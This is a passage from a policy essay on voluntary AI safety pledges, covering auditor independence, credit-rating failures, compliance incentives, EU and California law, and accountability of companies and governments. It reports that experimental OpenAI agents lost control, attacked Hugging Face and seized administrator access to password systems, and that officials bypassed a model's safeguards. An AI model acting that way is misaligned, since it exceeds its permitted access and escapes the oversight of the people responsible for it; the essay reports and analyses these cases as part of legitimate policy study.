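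Evaluators could in turn capture a regulator that lacks their expertise. Auditing firms, for instance, have an interest in persuading governments to require the services they already sell. Desai describes one such service, from the American accountants' body AICPA and the firm AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common audit of a company's security and data controls, with a certificate for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter. These tests could make the audit much more informative. But a government that adopted the package because it was ready to buy might check only what auditors find easy to document. A company could have perfect records of who approved a model's release without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

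Government institutes are more exposed to capture by the regulator, since they belong to it. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025 that covered both possible investment in data centres and information sharing with the AI Security Institute. The government therefore has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a company that its institute tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, based largely on weights it had downloaded. The criticism may well be correct, but a government that wants American AI to succeed abroad has more reason to publicise weaknesses in Chinese models than in American ones. This doesn't prove that either government has suppressed a result, but clear rules for publishing results, including unwelcome ones, would make that suspicion easier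 to dismiss.

### What went wrong with credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies are the best-known example of private checkers that governments rely on and that take payment from the parties they check. An agency such as Moody's judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. An issuer that disliked a rating could take its next bond to a competing agency.

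Governments then gave the ratings an official function. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to use ratings from recognised agencies in deciding how much capital brokers needed. The Basel Committee did something similar for banks in its 2004 standard, Basel II, which required capital equal to 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Under its standard method, a bank that bought a $100 million mortgage security with the highest rating counted it as $20 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $1.6 million of capital. If the security had a rating near the bottom of investment grade, the bank counted the full $100 million and needed $8 million.

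In the RIT model, the committee and the national authorities were the regulators, the agencies were the intermediaries, and the banks were the targets. The issuers who paid the agencies were often banks themselves. Issuers wanted high ratings because these made a security cheaper for other banks to hold, and so easier to sell. Agencies wanted the issuers' business, and many buyers needed a rating to satisfy a rule, even if they doubted that the rating was accurate.

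The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This was partly because issuers paid for the ratings, and partly because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. But an agency with a better model would have risked losing customers to one with a more generous model.

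Official reliance also made the agencies hard to replace. The main agencies rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy in December 2001, yet Basel II expanded the official use of ratings less than three years later. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. But issuers still pay for most ratings, and the same three agencies still dominate the market. The Basel Committee's 2017 revisions continued to let banks use ratings in countries that allow it. In *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, Kruck (2017) argues that regulators find it much easier to give such agencies power than to take it back. By the time an agency fails, regulators, investors and contracts may depend on it, and regulators may not have developed an alternative.

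Audits paid for by the target company may be tolerable when someone else can examine the auditor and punish bad work, as in financial auditing. Listed companies in the United States pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms must follow legal rules on independence, and a public body has inspected their work since 2002. The rating agencies faced little supervision of this kind before the crisis.

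AI audits do not yet have the official standing that credit ratings had. If governments later make a favourable audit a condition for public contracts or lighter regulation, demand for favourable audits will grow. The safest time for governments to set standards for auditors is before then, while they can still reject an unsuitable firm without disrupting anything that depends on its audits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors under the 2026 pledges

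The White House accord of September 2026 lets companies choose who checks whether they keep their pledges. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that an internal team and an external auditor both assess a company's controls, and that the board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems.

The December deadlines made the arrangement clearer. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that hires an auditor normally also chooses and pays it. The wording also seems to broaden the task from assessing whether controls work to monitoring the safety of models. An auditor could confirm that a company runs every test in its plan without judging whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

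Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the commitment to have an external auditor by 31 December with audits of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists full access and let them decide what to examine, while another might hire a firm that had advised on its controls and limit the audit to a few of those controls. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Desai has a commercial interest in these measures, but they would help.

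Under the accord, the six companies will also meet regularly to work out common safety standards. If auditors use those standards as their criteria, the companies will have chosen the auditor, paid for the audit and written the criteria. They may well write good standards, since they know the technology best, but an outsider would need to see the auditors' reports to judge. The four layers of control that Mascellino describes do not include publishing those reports. Stan notes that there is also no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may learn in January only whether each company has hired an auditor.

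The Paris Call goes further on independence but is just as vague about how evaluators are appointed. It does not specify whether an authority or the developer chooses the evaluator, who pays, or who decides that an evaluator is qualified. Developers promised only support "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under those arrangements they mostly decide which evaluators to admit, so they could reasonably read the promise as permission to continue doing so.

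The Call does more to help outside scorers. Its signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and stress-test results. Scorers could then compare companies directly instead of searching for evidence in blog posts and technical reports. How much this helps would depend largely on who decides what counts as sensitive, which the text doesn't specify.

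There is experimental evidence that it matters who appoints and pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

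The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment alone would achieve. Pollution is also much easier to measure a second time than the risk from an AI model. But most of the design could carry over. The six companies could pay into a common fund, the White House task force could assign auditors from a list of qualified ones, and a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies would have to agree to this and give up choosing who examines them.

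## What gives companies a reason to comply

Even an independent auditor can only report that a company has broken a promise. Whether the company keeps it depends largely on how much keeping it would cost and what the company would lose by breaking it. Orchestration theory gives little reason to expect companies to keep expensive promises. Abbott and colleagues argue that enlisting volunteers tends to fail when a task carries a high risk of heavy losses, because volunteers have little reason to take it on.

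### Mercenaries and tax collectors

Their example is the condottieri, the military contractors Italian states hired during the Renaissance. The states wanted quick, cheap victories, while the condottieri wanted to earn a living and stay alive. Although the states were formally in charge, they could not make the condottieri fight a battle that might kill them, or stop them from joining the winning side halfway through.

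Early modern governments had a similar problem with taxes. They relied on unpaid local notables to collect them, and the notables tended to overlook what they themselves owed. The state lost that revenue, and other taxpayers resisted more because the system looked unfair. The solution in both cases was to give the work to paid, strictly controlled state agents.

Abbott and colleagues make this argument about intermediaries. AI companies are mainly the targets of summit pledges, so applying the argument to them extends the theory. The reasoning still seems to hold, because it depends on who bears the loss. At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. A company that keeps that promise could lose months of revenue and many of its customers. Most of the other Seoul promises cost much less to keep. For example, a few employees can write a safety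 framework.

The theory therefore predicts that companies will keep easy promises, such as publishing a framework, more often than the promise to halt development of a model that is too dangerous. So far, more signatories have published a framework than have set conditions for halting development, which fits the prediction. This is weak evidence, because some companies may not have expected to build a model that dangerous.

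The tax collectors are the closer comparison. A developer loses little by closing the account of a customer who writes malicious software, much as a notable lost little by taxing a neighbour. Judging its own new model strictly is harder because the developer itself bears the loss.

Unlike a tax collector, a developer could suffer badly from its own leniency. If its model helped someone start an epidemic, it would face lawsuits and perhaps go out of business, so it has some reason to be careful even without a pledge. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause the general release of new advanced models also shows that a company will sometimes make a sacrifice that nobody has forced on it.

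### The cost of waiting and the cost of breaking a pledge

An example with invented numbers shows how these costs interact. A developer finds that its new model exceeds the threshold for help with biological weapons, and that better safeguards would take six months to build. If it waits while its rivals release their models, it loses $3 billion in profit. If it releases the model immediately, there is a 30% chance that outsiders discover the broken pledge, which would cost it $2 billion in business. There is also a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $500 billion.

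The developer's expected cost of breaking the pledge is $1 billion, made up of $0.6 billion from discovery (a 30% chance of losing $2 billion) and $0.4 billion from a disaster (a 2% chance of losing $20 billion). Waiting would cost $3 billion, so a developer that considered only its own finances would release the model. The release's expected harm to everyone else is $10 billion.

A developer has more reason to comply if a breach is certain to be discovered, if a regulator can fine the developer, or if its rivals also wait. The table assumes that the fine is $1.5 billion and that waiting costs only $0.8 billion if no rival gets ahead.

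| Situation | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of breaking the pledge | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals release, 30% chance of discovery | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | Release |
| Rivals release, discovery certain | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion | Release |
| Rivals release, 30% chance of discovery and a fine | $3.0 billion | $1.45 billion | Release |
| Rivals release, discovery certain and followed by a fine | $3.0 billion | $3.9 billion | Wait |
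| Rivals wait, 30% chance of discovery | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion | Wait |

With these numbers, neither perfect checking nor a large fine alone gives a company enough financial reason to wait while its rivals continue. If the rivals wait too, a modest chance of discovery is enough, so it matters a lot whether signatories trust one another. Real companies do not know these figures, and their managers may care about more than money. But a manager who wants to wait will find it harder to persuade the board if waiting costs three times as much as breaking the pledge.

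### Voluntary commitments in a model of an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies when pledges work in a race. It uses an evolutionary game, a mathematical model in which simulated teams tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

Two teams compete for a large prize. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out everything the team has earned. In the main examples, the prize is worth 10,000, a safe team needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast.

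Suppose the risk of disaster is 50%. Two safe teams finish together and share the prize, so each earns 50 per round. An unsafe team racing a safe one would earn 150 per round by winning the whole prize, but the risk of disaster reduces its average to 75. The table shows what one team earns per round, leaving out the small sums that teams earn or spend along the way.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
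|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

Individual and collective interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of an unsafe team. At a speed of 1.5, this range is about 33% to 78%. Within it, a team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were safe. Above it, teams tend to choose safety without any pledge. Below it, skipping precautions gives both teams a higher average return.

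Han and colleagues then let the teams pledge to each other to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and a team that declines can take risks without punishment. If a team pledges and then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A penalty of 1 reduces the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so a safe team moving at 1 overtakes it. A penalty of 0.5 slows the cheater only to the safe team's speed, and pledges then work less well.

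In the model, commitments backed by effective penalties made unsafe behaviour less common where it was collectively harmful, without suppressing risk-taking where it was beneficial. When punishing a rival did too much harm to the punishing team, some cheaters survived. In much of the range of conflict, the most successful strategy was to promise safety and punish cheaters, but take risks if the rival refused to commit. Similarly, the remaining promises to delay in Anthropic's revised framework depend partly on what competitors do.

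The model is a simulation and contains no data on real companies. Its most important assumption for the Seoul pledge is that someone detects and punishes breaches during the race, because the Seoul text provides for neither. Signatories would also find it harder to punish one another, because rivals that agreed to withhold business from a cheater might break competition law. US lawmakers made that accusation against the banks' climate alliance. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce such promises, but no summit pledge uses one.

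The model also measures collective benefit too narrowly for severe risks, because it includes only the teams' own earnings. At a 25% risk of disaster, two unsafe teams earn about 56 each per round, compared with 50 each for two safe teams, so unsafe development scores better in the model. If the disaster were an epidemic, most victims would have no share in the prize. The case for letting companies opt out of a pledge without consequences is therefore much weaker for biological weapons than for a product that might merely fail.

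### Rewards for signing and for complying

Governments that convene AI companies can use several inducements besides punishment, but most of these reward a company much more for signing a pledge than for keeping it.

**Endorsement and access to leaders.** A company that signs at the White House gets public praise from a president and a chance to discuss policy. In orchestration theory, such support gives a governor influence if the governor can later withdraw it. None of the summit pledges provides for withdrawing support. The Swiss government could still limit invitations to the June 2027 Geneva summit to companies that have published a safety framework. This might influence a small developer that wants recognition, but a leading company would lose little by staying away, and its absence would also embarrass the host.

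Reputation gives companies a reason to comply only if people notice broken promises and care about them. The share prices of the 88 companies that missed their 2020 climate targets did not fall significantly. AI companies attract more attention, but published scores mostly reward disclosure, so a company might improve its reputation more easily by publishing another policy than by delaying a model.

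Rivals can raise standards by publishing better safeguards that customers then expect from every company. They are also the main reason a company loses out by waiting, and one that falls behind is unlikely to win back its customers by pointing to a pledge. Rivals are therefore more likely to encourage cheap or commercially useful precautions than a long halt.

**Investors.** Shareholders profit from early releases but lose money if a company faces large lawsuits or an accident. In the United States, investors can also sue a listed company for misleading them about something important to its business, which could include its safety practices. That gives Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, another reason to describe its safeguards accurately. It is a weaker reason to strengthen them, since a company can admit to a weakness and still release the model.

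**Government contracts.** When a government buys an AI system, it could write a pledge into the contract. The pledge would then bind the company, and the government could cancel the contract if the company broke the pledge. But an agency that depended on the best available model might be as reluctant to cancel as governments are when arms manufacturers deliver late. Some government customers also want fewer restrictions. A developer that bans military use, for instance, gives up sales to the armed forces.

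Political scientists speak of a "shadow of hierarchy" when people cooperate voluntarily because they expect the government to compel them if they don't. The threat of law is weak in Washington. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (31 July 2026) called for an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and criticised the lack of legally binding standards, but Congress was still at an impasse two months later.

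The American states are a more credible threat. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is building his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme. Industry and some Republican lawmakers want California to defer to the federal government. If Congress blocked state laws without passing its own, companies would lose one of their better reasons to comply.

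### Seoul promises in European and Californian law

The European Union and California have turned parts of the Seoul approach into law. Both kept the safety framework as the central document and added a public authority that can penalise companies.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. The act leaves the details to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The legal duties apply either way, and a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets them.

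California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

| Seoul promise | EU AI Act and code of practice | California act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Signatories give a framework to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where this is necessary to control risk | A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it |
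| Set risk thresholds | Signatories define measurable risk tiers | The developer describes its own thresholds |
| Halt if the risk is too high | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | No general duty to halt |
| Involve outsiders | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
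| Explain changes | Signatories update the framework and inform the AI Office | The developer publishes major changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| **Who enforces it** | European Commission, through the AI Office | California's attorney general |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

European law goes further on the most expensive promise, which is to withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable. A signatory still judges first whether a risk is acceptable, but the Commission can disagree and order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about a release.

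California mainly enforces what a company has written in its own framework. If the framework promises a halt at a certain threshold and the developer carries on, the attorney general can sue. METR found in December 2025 that Amazon's and xAI's frameworks contained no such promise, which left no halt to enforce. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes its reasons. A $1 million fine would be small compared with the billions that a delay might cost, although a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do more damage than the fine.

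The California act also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This addresses a weakness of the voluntary system, in which scorers must rely on what companies publish about themselves. But the attorney general still needs evidence that a statement was false, and most of that evidence is inside the company. The act partly addresses this problem by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers.

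### The lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face

California's first major case over the loss of control of AI agents relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not the new AI act. One possible reason is that the act concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but there is no sign that it did harm on that scale.

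Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI deliberately leaves out some safeguards when it trains and tests models, and according to the state, it did this in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It has since told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

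The state is asking the court to decide two main questions. The first is whether OpenAI's way of testing models created a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers harms to a whole community, such as pollution or a blocked road. The second is whether OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.

The second question has wider consequences for voluntary pledges. OpenAI can be liable under the Unfair Competition Law if its public statements about its own practices were misleading. The court does not have to find that OpenAI broke the Seoul commitments, or that those commitments bind anyone. A company that voluntarily promises careful testing and then tells the public that it tests carefully could therefore face penalties if that public statement is misleading, even though the promise itself is unenforceable.

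The state seeks an injunction, the surrender of improper gains, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian users and counted each user as one violation, the total would be $2.5 billion.

The injunction may matter more. In the September accord, OpenAI promised to give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from accessing other systems in unintended ways. A court could order OpenAI to take similar precautions and punish it for contempt if it disobeyed.

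OpenAI objects that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major developer faces. That would not make its conduct lawful, but it raises a fair concern that rivals might decide to disclose less if only the company with the best-known incident is sued. Companies could also respond to a ruling against OpenAI by making vaguer safety claims, which would be harder to prove false. The California act limits that response for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework.

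Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, had already sued OpenAI over the same attack. It filed the suit on 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the White House accord. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST alleges OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and asks the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm".

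If the court accepts this argument, OpenAI could not avoid responsibility by blaming its agents. LASST would still have to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI knowingly gained access to Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so. That may be difficult if the company did not know about the attack until it was over. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Both cases are at an early stage.

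### The June 2026 directive

The US government can also act against a company without a lawsuit or a new law. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

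The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had meanwhile worked with regulators and added a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to exploit the model, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

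The directive took two leading models off the market in an evening, which showed that the government had power over the company that makes them. The same administration's choice of a voluntary accord three months later was therefore partly political. The directive may also have made the accord more effective, because all six companies had seen what the government could do to a developer whose safeguards worried it.

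The government's power was still limited and crude. It used export controls, which concern foreign access and would not obviously let it make a company hire an auditor or set a risk threshold. It would probably need legislation from Congress to do that. The order also affected American customers whom it did not mention, because Anthropic could not safely keep the models available only to them.

Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, previously known software flaws, and found that other public models could discover them too. Anthropic argued that by that standard no developer could release a new model. The company had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the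 government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

Compulsion can therefore change a company's behaviour quickly without giving it clear guidance on what to do next time. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Seoul commitments have roughly the opposite problem. They set out in advance what companies should assess but give nobody the power to block a release.

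The directive also does not apply to every government that convenes companies. Britain and South Korea could not have shut down an American model worldwide, so they had an alternative to a soft pledge only for domestic companies and domestic sales.

### Whether pledges delay legislation

Critics can object that voluntary pledges, like orchestration more generally, delay stronger arrangements. Companies can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary because they have already agreed to do what it would require. If this argument succeeds, a pledge could leave the public worse off even if every signatory keeps it, because it would replace a stronger rule that also applied to companies that did not sign.

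American federal policy offers some support for this view. Three years after the Biden administration presented the first White House pledge as a step towards legislation, Congress had passed no comparable law. But Congress has also failed to agree on many technology laws where there was no pledge. The pledges may have been a convenient response to that impasse. President Trump's opposition to federal AI legislation might also have produced the same result without them.

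The European evidence suggests the opposite. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first pledge, and the EU adopted it in 2024. By the time experts wrote the code of practice, many companies had published safety frameworks that could serve as models. The pledges may have made the law easier to apply, because it was difficult for companies to call a framework impractical after promising to write one.

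California's history supports a different criticism, that pledges weaken laws more than they delay them. In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual independent audits. The act he signed a year later does neither, and its central duty resembles what companies had promised at Seoul. Newsom objected to the first bill mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost, so the veto should not be attributed to the pledge. Still, the existing frameworks gave legislators a ready-made compromise that the largest companies could accept at little extra cost.

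A government could reduce the risk of delay by announcing a deadline together with the pledge. It might say that it will propose legislation if fewer than nine in ten signatories have published an adequate framework within a year. Companies would then have a reason to comply and to press one another to do so, because one company's failure could bring regulation for all. The threat would work only if the companies believed the government could pass the law.

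## Who answers to whom for a broken pledge

A company that breaks a summit pledge may lose little money, but someone might still be able to make it explain itself. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens calls an actor accountable to a forum if the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He developed this definition to study European Union institutions, and it is narrower than politicians' use of "accountability" for almost any kind of good conduct.

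A minister in front of a parliament meets all of these conditions. The minister has to appear, members can ask follow-up questions and condemn what they hear, and parliament can call for a resignation. Consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Most ombudsmen and audit offices cannot enforce their findings, but they report to a minister or a parliament that can apply pressure, an arrangement Bovens calls diagonal accountability.

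AI pledges rely heavily on publishing information and consulting people, but neither meets the definition. There may be no particular body that examines the published information, and consultation comes before a decision, while accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Under the second heading of the Seoul commitments, reproduced by AGORA, companies are "accountable for safely developing and deploying" their models. The paragraph below that heading calls for companies to set up internal governance, assign roles and provide resources, but it does not name anyone outside the company to whom they must answer.

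### Mistral AI's missing safety framework

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories without one, including the French developer Mistral AI. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, so there is little dispute about the evidence. France had two reasons to ask about the missing framework, as Mistral's home government and as host of the summit where the deadline fell.

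Bovens wrote long before the AI summits, but his questions are easy to apply to the bodies that might have called Mistral to account.

| Possible forum | Could it require an explanation? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and South Korea, as hosts at Seoul | No, but they could ask | Publish a list of who kept the promise, or remove Mistral from the list of signatories |
| France, as the next host | No, but it controlled the agenda and the invitations | Raise the matter at the summit, or withhold an invitation |
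| France, as home government | Only under a law | Propose legislation, or set conditions in public contracts |
| Legislatures | Sometimes, from witnesses in their own country | Criticise the company, question ministers, change the law |
| Shareholders | Yes, through the company's own procedures | Replace directors or sell their shares |
| Courts | Only if someone has a legal claim | Award damages or order the company to act |
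| The public | No | Criticise the company or buy from a competitor |

Britain and South Korea had a strong claim to an explanation, because the companies had made their promise to the two governments as well as to the public. The governments also controlled the list of signatories. But the Seoul text sets no conditions for removing a company, so Mistral could have complained of unfair treatment if the governments had removed it and kept five others.

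At the Paris summit, France could have publicly asked each signatory whether it had published a framework. It may have asked Mistral privately, but the public cannot judge a private answer. France had more opportunities than any other government to question Mistral, but it also had a reason not to embarrass the company, because it wanted its best-known AI developer to succeed.

Shareholders have more formal power over Mistral than any host government does, but they may not care about a missing document that costs the company nothing. Breaking a voluntary promise to publish something is rarely grounds for a legal claim, though Mistral would be more exposed to one if it had advertised that it had kept the pledge. Any duties under the EU's AI Act would apply even if Mistral had never signed the pledge at Seoul.

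Members of the public did judge whether companies had kept their pledges. A week after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, had not fully kept theirs. It warned that companies could profit from the reputation a safety promise brings without keeping the promise, and said governments and civil society had to prevent this. Mistral had no obligation to respond to the report.

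Mistral defended its safety approach to the news outlet Axios in 2026, after it came last in a ranking. Bovens accepts that a journalist can be a forum and bad publicity a consequence. But Mistral could have declined to comment, and it could choose what to talk about. A company obliged to explain its missing framework would have had to give a reason and perhaps a new date.

### What governments have to answer for

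Companies should answer for whether they kept a pledge, and governments for having relied on it. That includes explaining why they thought a voluntary promise was enough, whether they checked that the company kept it, and what they did when a company fell short. Governments already have a forum for this in their own legislatures.

In July 2025, a British MP asked what the government was doing to make sure that the Seoul signatories honoured their commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied: "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. The exchange appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

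MPs asked two other questions, both about Google. The first, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was whether the government would hold talks with the company about its compliance. The second was how the government assessed Google's compliance in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to Parallel Parliament, Clark gave the same answer to both. She welcomed a framework that Google had recently published but did not say whether the company had kept its promises. The minister's answer gave the MPs almost nothing they could use to judge either Google or the government.

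Some legislators then wrote to the company instead. In 2025, 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI, 2025), an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI to the head of Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of violating its safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a timely safety report (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The signatures drew press attention to the complaint, but a member of parliament who signs an open letter has no more right to a reply than any other citizen.

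By 2026 questions had moved from the companies' conduct to the government's reliance on them. In May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were insufficient and what the government would do to introduce enforceable standards. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited existing regulations that apply where people use AI and new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Neither point deals with a model that becomes dangerous while a company is still developing it.

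After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering new legal requirements, and how confident it was in developers' safety tests before release. She requested a reply within two weeks and said she intended to publish it. Her letter had a named respondent, a deadline and a public record, none of which the Seoul pledge provides for questions to a company.

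Questions like Onwurah's can hold a government responsible for its own choices. They are less useful for finding out whether a company has kept its pledge, unless the government has investigated and is willing to publish its findings.

### Credit at the signing and distance afterwards

Orchestration theory suggests that a government might prefer not to investigate because keeping its distance makes it easier to avoid blame. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the separatists in eastern Ukraine, who were useful to Russia only if people did not believe that it controlled them.

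When companies sign a summit pledge, ministers can present the promises as the government's achievement. If a company later breaks one, they can point out that the promise was voluntary and the company's own. Outsiders also find it hard to decide which government should have acted. Bovens describes a similar difficulty inside large organisations as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can easily tell who is responsible. In Mistral's case, Britain and South Korea announced the promise, France hosted the meeting where it fell due, and the company was supposed to write the document.

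The hosts claimed credit. According to the UK government's press release, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at Seoul that the commitments "ensure" leading companies would provide transparency and accountability. The next day the government announced that developers that had not yet published frameworks would do so before the summit in France. Both times the government presented the outcome as settled, although nobody had the job of checking it.

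Britain added the last four signatories only three days before the Paris summit opened, MLex reported. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.ai, therefore had only days to produce a framework, and neither had done so by the end of the year. The UK government's page for the commitments records the addition as an update but does not show which companies had published anything.

France had different priorities from the earlier hosts. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American research institute CSIS, describes a shift from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. The summit's declaration commended the earlier meetings for advancing international cooperation, but said of the companies' promises only "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Britain refused to sign. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, by then prime minister, said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance,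 according to TVC News. The complaint was reasonable, but Britain had left the same lack of clarity at Seoul.

In November 2026 France claimed credit for a pledge of its own. President Macron wrote that "we have obtained commitments from everyone", in a French post that Stanciuc quotes. The United States had not signed, so Macron may have meant something less formal than a signature. The text published by the Élysée lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, but does not mention that several companies had missed the Seoul deadline. Mistral was among the signatories in Paris.

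It is harder to show that any host set out to avoid blame. Britain changed its government less than two months after the Seoul summit, France had its own agenda, and the series has no permanent staff to remind a new host of old promises. These causes could produce the same neglect as deliberate avoidance. Claiming credit can even make a government easier to hold to account, since opponents can quote its words, though this works poorly when the leader who made the claim has left office.

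### Voters, constraints and debate

Abbott and colleagues discuss three standards scholars use to judge whether governance is legitimate, meaning whether people have good reason to accept it: control by voters, limits on every actor's power, and open debate. Bovens finds three very similar purposes for accountability: to give citizens control, to prevent abuses of power, and to help officials learn from their mistakes.

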